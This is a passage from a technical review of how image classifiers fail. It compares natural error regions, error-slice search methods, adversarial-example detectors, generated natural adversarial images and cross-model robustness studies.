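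Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, made complete maps of the probability that each of four ImageNet networks gave to the correct class, but over only two parameters, the camera's horizontal and vertical angles. For each of 100 objects in ten classes, they moved the camera all the way around the object and from 10 degrees below the horizontal to directly overhead, taking a picture about every 3 degrees.

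The maps contain connected areas of failure. Some are holes completely surrounded by an area where the network is confident and correct. Hamdi and Ghanem call these holes "semantic traps". They were most common for Inception-v3, especially on complicated shapes such as chairs. A hole on a two-parameter map may still connect to other failures through a third parameter, such as distance. Different networks also had holes at the same viewpoints, and Hamdi and Ghanem suggest that ImageNet contains few photographs from those angles.

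They measured the correct areas by starting at four viewpoints and expanding a rectangle around each while the network stayed reliably right. The average rectangle covered 16.79% of the map for ResNet-50 and 7.92% for Inception-v3, although Inception-v3 was slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The comparison probably favours ResNet-50, because the researchers kept only objects that a ResNet had scored highly enough on average. The figures also aren't accuracy rates, since a rectangle can miss correct viewpoints elsewhere on the map.

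### Failures after training on every viewpoint

If gaps in the training photographs cause these regions, training on all viewpoints should remove them. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks on about half a million rendered images, with 1,000 random views of each object. Each scene had one to four lights. Ten numbers described the camera (position, aim, tilt and field of view), and 11 described each light. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images.

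The networks still made many errors, with accuracies from 58% to 82% on the objects they had trained on. But when Madan and colleagues plotted the errors against the camera's settings, they found no clear pattern, such as more errors on upside-down objects or unusual viewpoints.

This contrast with the earlier maps suggests that the large pose regions come mainly from what the training photographs leave out. However, the comparison is not controlled, because the objects, networks and range of poses also differed. The plots could also miss regions that depend on a combination of settings. For example, an object looks tiny when the camera is far away and has a wide field of view, and a plot of either setting alone would blur a region that depends on both.

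Small changes to the scene still caused errors after this training. Madan and colleagues started with correctly classified images and used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly tries a batch of nearby settings and samples the next batch around the most damaging ones. All the images stayed within the range of the training data. The distances in the table are average changes as a share of each parameter's range.

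| Network | Errors found by moving the camera | Average change | Errors found by changing the lights | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| Anti-aliased network | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Vision transformer | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

Covering viewpoints evenly therefore seems to have removed the obvious failure regions but not the sensitivity to small changes. If so, missing viewpoints are a cause of the regions but not the main cause of the sensitivity.

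Madan and colleagues instead attribute the sensitivity to true class boundaries, which they argue are close to most inputs in high-dimensional data. Their evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a network had to separate points drawn from two boxes with up to 500 dimensions. The errors formed a contiguous region near the edge of a class, as many natural errors did in the task with self-crossing curves. In 20 dimensions, the errors also depended on the network's random initial weights. The search found a nearby error for 99% of correct points when the researchers changed the initial weights of a robust network, but for only 8% when they kept those weights and drew new training data.

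The explanation fits the rendered objects less well. Moving the camera never turns a chair into a car, so no camera setting is close to a true boundary between classes. A few views may be ambiguous as pictures, but they would support the explanation only if the errors were concentrated on them.

All these maps describe networks from 2021 or earlier. The pose regions are probably smaller in more recent models, since Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people on Ollikka and colleagues' easier, two-choice test in 2024.

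### Searching a test set for error slices

Rendering works only for inputs that a program can draw. For ordinary photographs and text, researchers search a labelled test set for groups of similar examples that the model often gets wrong.

The method of d'Eon and colleagues, called the Spotlight, searches the network's last-layer representations for a round region with a high average loss. If $x_i$ is the representation of example $i$ and $\ell_i$ its loss, a spotlight with centre $\mu$ gives the example the weight

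$$k_i=\max\bigl(1-\tau\|x_i-\mu\|^2,\;0\bigr),$$

where a larger $\tau$ makes the region smaller. The method then chooses $\mu$ and $\tau$ to solve

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\;\frac{\sum_i k_i\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i k_i\ge S.$$

Without the minimum size $S$, the spotlight would shrink to the single worst example. For images, d'Eon and colleagues set $S$ to 2% of the dataset. They find further regions by reducing the losses of the examples already covered and searching again.

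Besides side views, the spotlights on faces contained young children and shadowed or partly hidden faces. On ImageNet, they included people at work, tools, green plants (often with an animal hidden among them), and dogs. Simply listing the images with the highest losses produced no such groups. Results on chest X-rays and on a question-answering test were more ambiguous.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search in a different space. They represent each image with CLIP, so that the space reflects what an image shows rather than how the tested network classifies it. They then fit a mixture model, which treats the dataset as a blend of overlapping clouds. Each cloud $j$ has its own position in the space, its own mix of true labels $y$ and its own mix of the network's answers $\hat y$. Fitting maximises

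$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i\mid j)\,P(y_i\mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid j)^{\gamma},$$

where $z_i$ is the image's representation. With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary clustering, which ignores the network's errors. A large $\gamma$ groups examples by type of error, even if they look quite different.

To test such tools, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with known slices, using photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created weaknesses by making a subclass rare in the training data, by making an attribute misleadingly predictive of the label, or by mislabeling examples in a subclass. Domino found the known slice in 36% of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

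On photographs with trained networks, searching the tested network's own last layer was nearly 15 percentage points less precise than searching CLIP's space or that of another separately trained image model. The gap was much smaller when the network relied on a misleading attribute, probably because its last layer then represents that attribute. A network that never learned to distinguish a rare subclass may represent it almost the same way as the rest of its class, which would hide the slice.

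### Rewarding compactness directly

Yu and colleagues made coherence an explicit part of the search in 2025. Their method has four steps.

1. A pretrained model such as CLIP turns each validation image into a vector.
2. The method connects each image to its ten nearest neighbours. It sets $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is one of the neighbours of image $i$, and $q_{ij}=0$ otherwise. Chains of neighbours approximate the data manifold.
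3. The method gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_w\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n,$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ is the largest share of them that the slice may contain.

4. The images with the largest weights become the error slice.

The first sum rewards high loss, and the second rewards choosing images that are one another's neighbours. The compactness of a finished slice $\hat S$ is

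$$\mathrm{MC}(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in\hat S}q_{ij},$$

the average number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in the slice. It ranges from 0 to 10, and a random 5% of the images would score about 0.5.

Yu and colleagues compared the methods on 886 of the publicly available test cases, all of which use photographs. The methods included PlaneSpot, published by Plumb and colleagues in 2023, which clusters a two-dimensional version of the representations together with the network's confidence. Precision at 10 is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked images that belong to the known slice.

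| Known weakness | PlaneSpot | Spotlight | Domino | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading attribute | 26.1% | 32.3% | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare subclass | 18.1% | 28.7% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 29.4% | 43.2% | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Even with the best method, four or five of the top ten images fall outside the known slice. Some of these may belong to other real weaknesses that nobody labelled. The labels are also imperfect. Yu and colleagues found that the networks did better than average on some of the supposedly weak slices, so they used only the worst slice in each case.

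### Coherent slices from scattered errors

A benchmark of this kind measures how well a tool finds a region that the researchers created. It doesn't show that the errors of an ordinary network form regions. Coherent output from a tool doesn't show this either, because an algorithm that rewards coherence will return a coherent slice from almost any set of errors.

Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of 10,000 images, with errors that fall at random. If we divide the images into 500 groups of 20 similar ones, the worst group will contain at least seven errors (35%) about 70% of the time. If that group's images all showed dogs in snow, we could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network has trouble with dogs in snow.

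The coherence of the slices Yu and colleagues found depends partly on their choice of $\lambda$. In one experiment, a network predicted whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, had blond hair. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 3 increased the compactness of the slice for blond people from 3.71 to 7.99. It also raised the network's accuracy on the slice from 18.1% to 45.1%, because making the slice more coherent meant including fewer errors.

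A permutation test would show whether the errors cluster more than expected by chance. Researchers would keep every image and its representation, shuffle the losses among the images, and run the same search again, perhaps a thousand times. If the slice found with the real losses had a higher average loss than nearly all the slices found with shuffled losses, the errors would be clustered. Compactness would be a poor test statistic because the search favors compact slices in every run. Researchers should also shuffle losses only within each class, because otherwise a class that is hard throughout would look like a cluster.

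Eyuboglu and colleagues ran a partly similar test on simulated networks, whose answers they generated so that errors were common in one known slice and random everywhere else. On photographs, an average of 5.7 of Domino's top ten images came from the known slice. This shows that Domino can often find a real cluster among random errors. A full null test would also remove the known slice and record how convincing the output looked without it.

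Testing a slice on new images avoids the problem more simply. In the example with 500 groups, new images from the worst group would have an error rate of 10%, since the original excess was due to chance. Yu and colleagues' experiments allow this check. After finding a slice in the validation images, they trained a small network to recognise its members from their representations, then applied it to separate test images.

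For blond people, the tested network's accuracy was 76.4% overall and 33.8% on the slice, and the example images from the slice are all of men. If the errors had been scattered, accuracy on the slice would have been within a few percentage points of accuracy on the whole category. With $\lambda$ set to zero, the search selects the validation images with the highest losses and does not reward coherence. Accuracy on the corresponding test images was even lower, at 27.8%, so these errors are predictable from what the images look like.

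Similar drops appeared for other data.

| Task and category | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on the slice |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour, people who are not blond | 98.2% | 75.7% |
| Chest X-rays, healthy patients | 91.0% | 63.3% |
| Chest X-rays, ill patients | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Online comments, toxic | 61.2% | 25.2% |
| Online comments, not toxic | 90.9% | 60.8% |

This is the best evidence here that natural errors cluster in ordinary datasets, but it supports only a weak kind of clustering. A slice could consist of several separate groups and still have low accuracy on new images. Some of its apparent errors could also come from wrong labels rather than mistakes by the network. Among images labeled as not blond, Domino's slice and the highest-loss images both included people who appeared to be blond.

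Collecting more data from a slice also helps, as one would expect if the weakness were real. When Yu and colleagues added photographs of blond men and photographs from the slice found among people who were not blond to the training data, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%. Adding the same number of random photographs raised it only to 42.4%. Average accuracy hardly changed in either case.

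### Isolated errors and human interpretation

Spotlight, Domino and the method of Yu and colleagues allow errors that belong to no slice, but none of them estimates how many such errors there are. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a newer tool for object detectors, represents each missed or false detection by the object and its surroundings, compresses these representations to ten dimensions, and looks for dense clusters. It explicitly sets aside errors outside these clusters as noise. For a car detector, one cluster consisted of airport scenes and another of motorcycles.

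Clustering only the errors can also produce clusters where the detector is no weaker than elsewhere. If a tenth of all pictures came from airports, about a tenth of randomly scattered errors would too, and they would form a cluster. Yan and colleagues therefore count the correct detections near each cluster and calculate the detector's accuracy in that region. A cluster indicates a weakness only if this accuracy is unusually low.

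People must then decide what the images in a slice have in common. Yan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Johnson and colleagues as evidence that experts' explanations can be inconsistent or biased. Automatic descriptions are also unreliable. Domino can choose the phrase that best matches a slice from thousands of candidates, and its first choice correctly named 35% to 41% of the known slices of photographs. A person who sees a plausible description may not notice how many images don't fit it, so the description needs to be tested on new images.

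### Confident errors and distance from the boundary

Some failure regions might contain only borderline cases, where the network gives two labels similar probabilities. Others might lie deep inside the region of a wrong class, where the network gives the wrong label a high probability. Methods that search for high loss tend to find the second kind. In a task with two classes, an image on the learned boundary has a loss of 0.69, while an image whose correct label gets a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6.

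The Spotlight found different kinds of errors in different models. A model that rated product reviews made errors on Spanish reviews, and it also classed reviews that mentioned returns or customer service as extremely negative. Many of the ImageNet slices, by contrast, contained images that the network could identify broadly, as dogs or tools for example, but couldn't assign to the right class. For a system that predicted film ratings, one slice contained action and adventure films whose ratings the system was highly uncertain about.

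The most confident errors were often not part of any region. Among the product reviews, the examples with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, such as a review that called a CD a waste of money but had a rating of four or five stars. On ImageNet, they included an image of a squirrel holding a slice of pizza, officially labelled "pizza". A high loss on a single example may therefore be due more to its label than to a failure of the network.

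Inception-v3 had low confidence in most of its wrong answers on rendered objects. Alcorn and colleagues report a median probability of 0.21 for these answers and 0.41 for correct ones. But errors with a probability of at least 0.7 occurred throughout the pose space, and the median object received 240 different wrong labels at that level of confidence. The pose region is therefore one connected area of error only in that the answer is wrong throughout, and it contains many smaller areas with different wrong labels.

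Confidence is also a poor measure of distance. If $m(x)$ is the difference between the network's scores for its wrong answer and for the correct class, the distance from $x$ to the boundary between them is roughly

$$\frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|}.$$

A confident error can be close to a decision boundary if the network's scores change steeply. In one example from Hamdi and Ghanem, turning the camera slightly around a teapot reduced Inception-v3's probability for "teapot" from 100% to almost zero. In pixel space, ordinary networks probably have a boundary close to almost every image, whether they classify it correctly or not. Paiton and colleagues' measurements suggest this for correctly classified images.

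In pose space, the network classifies objects correctly only in a few small areas, so many errors seem to be a large rotation or movement away from any correct answer. Yet a search that starts from a correctly classified pose can reach an error by turning the object 8 degrees, and that error probably belongs to the same large region as the overturned buses. This is perhaps the clearest case of overlap between errors found by small chosen changes and systematic natural failures. The overlap does not extend to pixel attacks, because turning an object by 8 degrees changes far more of the picture than those attacks allow.

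## Diagnostic methods tried on both kinds of error

One detector might catch both adversarial examples and natural errors, even if they have different causes. Testing this requires measuring natural errors separately, but most experiments compare only attacked images with unaltered ones. If the unaltered group includes a few natural errors, they barely change its average, so the results don't show whether the detector caught them.

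A detector can also look accurate in such a comparison but be of little use in practice if faults are rare. Suppose 1% of a network's inputs are faulty, and a detector flags 90% of the faulty inputs and 10% of the sound ones. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are faulty, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 sound inputs, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the sound inputs. If 10% of inputs were faulty, half of the original detector's alarms would be real.

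### Stability under random noise

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measure how much noise it takes to change a network's answer. They call an input $x$ $(\gamma,\sigma)$-stable if the network $C$ gives at least a share $\gamma$ of its noisy copies the same label as $x$ itself:

$$\Pr_{x'\sim N(x,\sigma^2I)}\bigl[C(x')=C(x)\bigr]\ge\gamma.$$

The $\gamma$-persistence of $x$ is the largest noise level up to which $x$ stays stable. Bell and colleagues mostly set $\gamma$ to 0.7. They estimate persistence with a binary search over noise levels, classifying random noisy copies of $x$ at each level they test. This doesn't require the correct label, so the method could run on new inputs.

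If the learned boundary is flat and lies at distance $r$ from $x$, the half-space formula for errors in noise gives a 0.7-persistence of about $1.9r$, so persistence gives the same information as distance. The two differ when the boundary is irregular. A thin spike of another class that almost touches $x$ makes the distance tiny but hardly changes the persistence, because few noisy copies of $x$ land in the spike.

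The table gives the average 0.7-persistence that Bell and colleagues measured in 2024. The MNIST attacks searched for small perturbations, and the ImageNet attacks started from photographs of goldfinches.

| Network | Natural images | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer, strongest weight penalty | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| MNIST, one layer, weakest weight penalty | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| MNIST, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.73 | 0.56 |
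| MNIST, convolutional, 64 channels | 0.81 | 0.087 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

Adversarial examples were much less stable than natural images in the larger networks, but more stable in the one-layer networks. Bell and colleagues explain that fooling these simple networks takes such a large perturbation that the image ends up far inside the wrong class. A detector that relied on low stability to identify adversarial examples would therefore fail on some networks.

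Bell and colleagues also followed a straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labelled an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply where the label changed. They take this as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class, because a flat boundary would give equal persistence at equal distances on either side. A simpler explanation may account for part of the general difference in persistence between natural and adversarial images: an attack that searches for the smallest sufficient perturbation stops just past the boundary, where persistence is low whatever the boundary's shape.

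The averages for natural images include both misclassified and correctly classified images. The 64-channel network misclassified 1% of test images, so a sample of 300 natural images would contain about three errors, too few to affect the average noticeably.

A detector based on noise stability would probably catch some natural errors and miss others. In the task with self-crossing curves, many natural errors were close to the true boundary. If they are also close to the learned boundary, they should have low persistence, but so should the correctly classified curves nearby, and the detector would flag both. The errors auditors most want to find are deep inside a failure region, and the detector would probably miss them because they should be about as stable as correct answers.

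### Distances in many directions

A single number such as persistence omits most of the information about an input's surroundings. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) looked in more directions and at greater distances from each input, and recorded how far away the learned boundary was and which classes lay on the other side.

He and colleagues also built an attack, OptMargin, whose adversarial examples keep their wrong label under small further perturbations. These examples evaded a defence that checks only a small ball around each input. But the decision boundaries farther out didn't resemble those around benign inputs, so measuring them could reveal the attack. They cautioned that they had tried only a few attacks, and hoped others would design more evasive ones.

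OptMargin illustrates a general problem for detectors. An ordinary attack is designed only to make the network err, but an attacker who knows about the detector can also try to keep its score in the normal range. Fewer perturbations do both, but some usually remain, because errors lie close to an image in many directions. Even Nakkiran's attack, which had to fool one network but not ten others, almost always succeeded. Tests that use only attacks designed without knowledge of the detector therefore tend to overstate how well it works.

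Natural errors don't adapt to a detector, so this problem doesn't arise with them. But He and colleagues compared adversarial examples with benign ones, which does not show whether the boundaries around a natural error differ from those around a correct answer. If the network has learned to assign a group of unusual images to the wrong class, the boundaries around them may look ordinary.

### Covering part of the image

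Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, replace random noise with a small mask that slides across the image. The network classifies the image once for each of the mask's $n$ positions. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability it gives to class $j$ with the mask in position $i$, the image's score is

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2p_{ij}\Bigr).$$

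The part in brackets is the entropy of the network's answer, which is large when the network spreads its probability over many classes. With ten classes, an even spread gives 3.32 bits, while 99% on one class with the rest spread evenly gives about 0.11 bits.

Li and colleagues compared original CIFAR-10 images with adversarial examples from nine attacks. The adversarial examples had much higher scores, and a detector based on the score was more than 62% accurate in most cases and 96.5% accurate in the best. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and original images, guessing would be 50% accurate, so 62% would be a weak result.

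The formula also mixes two properties, since a score can be high either because covering part of the image changes the network's answer or because its prediction was already uncertain. Subtracting the entropy for the uncovered image would help to separate them.

Li and colleagues compared attacked images with the originals, which does not test the detector on natural errors. Inception-v3 was unsure of most of its wrong answers on rendered objects, so many of those errors would probably get high scores. The detector would then flag both kinds of error, but perhaps only because the network was unsure in both cases. It would also flag correct answers that the network was unsure about. A confident error based on the background would often get a low score, because a small mask cannot cover a large background such as a snowfield.

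### Detectors of unrealistic inputs

Some detectors flag inputs that appear to be far from the data manifold. They should do well against ordinary attacks, which tend to move inputs off the manifold. But natural errors are realistic inputs, so they are as close to the manifold as correctly classified inputs are. If such a detector falsely flags 10% of correctly classified images, it should also flag about 10% of natural errors, which is no better than choosing images at random.

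Nobody knows the true manifold, so a detector has to estimate it from examples. Realistic but rare images, such as photographs of overturned buses, may lie far from this estimate. The detector might therefore flag some natural failures, but it would also flag rare images that the network classifies correctly and miss errors on common images.

### Robust features as a vocabulary for failures

Adversarially trained networks can also help describe natural errors. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2021) use one to identify visual attributes whose presence or absence makes a different network perform badly.

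The method starts with a group of images, for example all those that share a true label or a label predicted by the tested network. A separate, adversarially trained network turns each image into a list of feature values. The method picks the features most informative about whether the tested network is wrong and fits a small decision tree to them. Each path through the tree is a rule, for example that one feature is below a certain threshold and another is above a certain threshold. If the tested network has an unusually high error rate on the images that match a rule, that rule describes a possible failure region.

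People then have to work out what each feature means. To help them, the method shows the images that activate the feature most, marks the relevant parts, and alters images to strengthen the feature. The last step depends on adversarial training, because strengthening a feature tends to produce a visible pattern in a robust network but may require only an invisible change in an ordinary one.

In 2021, Singla and colleagues reported that the method found important failures on ImageNet and that the pictures helped people understand the features. Later tools for finding error slices, such as Domino, often use CLIP features instead.

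Robust features are of limited use for testing whether the two kinds of error share a cause. If a network fails because of a faint non-robust pattern, a robust network probably does not represent that pattern, so a tree fitted to its features cannot identify it. The tree might instead select a visible attribute that tends to occur with the pattern, giving a convincing but wrong explanation. To test for a shared cause, researchers could fit one tree to robust features and another to non-robust ones, and compare how well each predicts natural errors on new images. The published work applies the method to natural failures and does not test it on adversarial examples.

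### Generating realistic errors

Guided generation uses the tested network's gradient, as an attack does, but is designed to produce a realistic image. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) does this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps to generate an image.

They start from the observation that natural errors often contain elements associated with the wrong class, which networks use as shortcuts. NatADiff therefore steers the image towards a mixture of its true class $y$ and a chosen wrong class $\tilde y$. At each step, the direction is

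$$-\frac1{\beta(t)}\bigl[\epsilon(x_t)+\omega(1-\mu)\,v_y+\mu\rho\,v_{y\cap\tilde y}\bigr]+s\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(\tilde y\mid x_t).$$

Here $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the diffusion model's estimate of the noise in the current image, and $\beta(t)$ is the noise level. The term $v_y$ adjusts the estimate towards images of the true class, and $v_{y\cap\tilde y}$ adjusts it towards images that match a prompt naming both classes. The final term is the attack, which raises the tested network's probability for the wrong class. The weights $\omega$, $\rho$ and $s$ control the strength of each influence, and $\mu$ controls how much of the mixture to include. Collins and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.2.

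They also average the tested network's outputs over several transformed copies of the image before computing the attack gradient. This makes the attack less likely to produce tiny perturbations, which rotations and crops often undo, and more likely to produce visible features of the wrong class.

The table shows how often networks misclassified the images when the attack used a ResNet-50. The last column is the average of the eight other networks' separate results. The wrong class was either random or the one whose name was closest in meaning to the true class.

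| Images | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H, a large vision transformer | Eight other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 3.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
| Earlier diffusion attack, similar class | 99.9% | 38.7% | 29.7% | 38.9% |
| NatADiff, random class | 96.9% | 55.3% | 36.8% | 51.8% |
| NatADiff, similar class | 99.3% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 64.3% |

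PGD examples hardly transferred between networks, while most NatADiff images fooled networks that were not used to make them. Adversarial training gave little protection against the NatADiff images. Networks also share many errors on the ImageNet-A photographs, so in how well they transfer, NatADiff images resemble natural errors more than pixel attacks do.

The transfer rates probably overstate the attack's effect, though. According to Collins and colleagues, the earlier diffusion attack changes a generated image only by a tiny perturbation. PGD's tiny perturbations had almost no effect on the eight other networks, yet those networks misclassified 39% of the images from the earlier attack. Even with random wrong classes, they misclassified 31%. This is probably because networks often misclassify the diffusion model's images without any attack, perhaps because the model does not always draw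 the exact class in the prompt. The error rate on the diffusion model's unattacked images would be a fairer baseline than the 5.7% for photographs.

### Do the generated images keep their label?

A misclassified image counts as a model error only if it still shows its true class. Collins and colleagues showed 60 NatADiff images to each of 22 people and asked which class they saw. They chose the true class in 91% of cases, the wrong class in 7% and neither in 2%.

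The result is good but covers only 148 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers picked those 148 because they are easy to recognise. The problem is probably worse for fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds. Choosing a wrong class similar to the correct one often leads to such distinctions, and Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting mistakes can be subtle.

A higher transfer rate can mean that the images no longer show their original class. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, raising $\mu$ from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the average success rate over all nine networks from 56.8% to 69.5%. But at high settings, some images contained both classes and others showed only the new one, so a network that assigned the new class to those others was right.

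### Do they resemble real test errors?

Collins and colleagues compared their images with the ImageNet-A photographs using the Fréchet inception distance. This standard measure captures how much the features of two sets of images differ in their averages and spread, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. For attacks on the ResNet-50, NatADiff scored 77.3 with random wrong classes and 95.9 with similar ones. Unaltered photographs scored 94.7.

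The evidence is mixed. The images with random wrong classes were closer to ImageNet-A than ordinary photographs were, but the images that transferred best were not. DiffAttack, which makes limited changes to existing photographs, was slightly closer than either version of NatADiff, at a distance of 76.8. When ViT-H was the tested network, the images with random wrong classes were at a distance of 93.5 and looked visibly worse.

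Two sets of images can also be similar overall and still fool networks for different reasons. A better test would check whether the generated images predict errors on real photographs. If NatADiff repeatedly fooled a network by putting one kind of object in a particular setting, researchers could collect real photographs of that combination and measure the error rate. A high rate would show that a search guided by an attack gradient can find systematic natural failures.

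NatADiff images also remained effective against defences that work against pixel attacks. Averaging a network's predictions over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of an image cut PGD's success rate on the ResNet-50 from 99.4% to 14.5%. It cut the success rate of NatADiff with similar classes only from 99.3% to 96.6%. This is partly by design, since NatADiff uses transformed copies when it generates the images.

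DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, is a more independent test. It reduced PGD's success to 21.9% and NatADiff's to 71.3%. Some of the remaining errors came from the defence itself, because it raised Inception-v3's error rate on the PGD images from 11.8% to 30.8%. The difference between the two attacks is still to be expected if DiffPure mainly removes off-manifold changes. Collins and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that real natural errors get past common defences.

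### Tests for natural vulnerabilities

The most direct way to learn whether part of a scene causes an error is to change only that part. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure based on this idea. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into a model and activates with a trigger.

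They call a feature of the input a natural vulnerability if altering it in a specific way changes a clean model's answer but not the true class. Their example is a model that has learned to associate football pitches with schools in aerial photographs. If someone built a pitch on a military base, the model might label the base a school.

Let $M$ be 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. For images of class $y$, the effect of changing attribute $Z_i$ from $z'$ to $z$ is

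$$\mathbb E\bigl[M\mid do(Z_i=z),\,Y=y\bigr]-\mathbb E\bigl[M\mid do(Z_i=z'),\,Y=y\bigr].$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone sets the attribute instead of observing it. A result of 0.3 would mean that the change raises the error rate by 30 percentage points.

In their trial, Reese and colleagues compared existing images instead of changing scenes. They assumed that the attributes are independent of the class and of one another, in which case this comparison gives the same answer as an intervention. They trained a vision transformer on a collection of more than a million satellite images in about 60 categories, and it reached 67% accuracy. They then split the images into two groups by hour of day, month, cloud cover or map zone, and compared the groups' error rates. For each category and attribute, they kept the split with the largest z-score, which is the difference in error rates divided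 by its expected random variation.

For military facilities, images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 had a significantly different error rate from the rest, with a z-score of −14.3. A group of five map zones had a lower error rate than the rest of the world, with a z-score of −15.5.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with nearly 300 possible time windows, because the largest of 300 random z-scores would rarely exceed 4 in size. Other differences between the images are a more serious concern. The five map zones cover a band of longitudes that includes much of the Middle East and East Africa, and military bases there may look different from those elsewhere. The independence assumption rules this out without testing it. The z-score is also a poor measure of the effect's size, because it grows with the number of images. If the overall error rate were about 33%, a z-score of 14.3 would mean a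 difference of roughly 21 percentage points for a window containing 1,000 images, but only 7 for one containing 10,000.

The splits could still help auditors find systematic failure regions, since the time and place of a photograph don't depend on the model's errors. Reese and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

In a separate experiment, they ran a visible, local form of adversarial attack, searching for small patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers err. They tested both clean models and models containing trojans, and excluded patches that had reproduced part of a planted trigger. The remaining patches worked about equally well on clean and trojaned models. None of those that matched the planted triggers in size and position succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Unoptimised patches were generally much weaker, so covering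 part of the sign does not explain most of the effect.

Reese and colleagues also suspected that natural vulnerabilities make trojan detectors raise false alarms. In most rounds of the programme's tests, between 4% and 14% of clean models triggered false alarms in at least half of the teams' detectors. These models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, though not in every round. Nobody established that they contained natural vulnerabilities, and comparing each model's vulnerability score with its false alarms remains future work. The patch attacks and the satellite image comparison used different models, so they cannot show whether a model that is easy to fool with a patch also has larger natural failure regions.

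## Comparisons across models: does adversarial robustness reduce natural errors?

Researchers can test many networks for both adversarial and natural errors and check whether the two error rates are correlated. If the two kinds of error have the same main cause, a change in training that removes much of that cause should make both rarer.

Adversarial training can also reduce a fault that causes both adversarial and natural errors while introducing a new fault. Suppose the shared fault causes 6 natural errors per 100 images, and adversarial training removes 3 of them but adds 5 others. The natural error rate then rises by 2 percentage points, and comparing only the average error rates would wrongly suggest that adversarial and natural errors have no shared cause.

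Most of these comparisons measure natural errors on test images that differ systematically from the training images, which is called distribution shift. A shifted test set usually mixes many kinds of difficulty, so the error rate on it is only a rough measure of any particular failure region.

### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Their natural shifts used only unmodified images, from datasets such as ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes.

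Models that do well on ordinary images also tend to do well on shifted ones. Among 78 models trained without any special method for robustness, ordinary accuracy explained nearly all of the variation on ImageNetV2 ($r^2=1.00$ after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve $\beta$ that predicts shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, and defined a model's effective robustness as the amount by which it beats the prediction:

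$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\bigr).$$

Relative robustness is how much a robustness method changes a model's accuracy on shifted images. A method can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness if it lowers accuracy on both standard and shifted images, but lowers shifted accuracy less than the drop in standard accuracy would predict.

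Among models that used robustness methods or extra data, effective robustness to PGD attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For effective robustness to image corruptions such as blur and noise, the correlation was 0.24. ImageNetV2 is not a very sensitive test, because ordinary accuracy predicts nearly all of the variation in its results, and the largest gains Taori and colleagues report for accurate models are about 2 percentage points. They reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts, which makes the weak correlation more convincing.

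Adversarially trained models did beat the prediction on video, by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. The test required a model to label every frame correctly in a short stretch of video whose frames look alike to people. But the models' relative robustness was negative. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frame than ResNet-50 models without adversarial training on the first dataset, and 0.7 points less accurate on the second.

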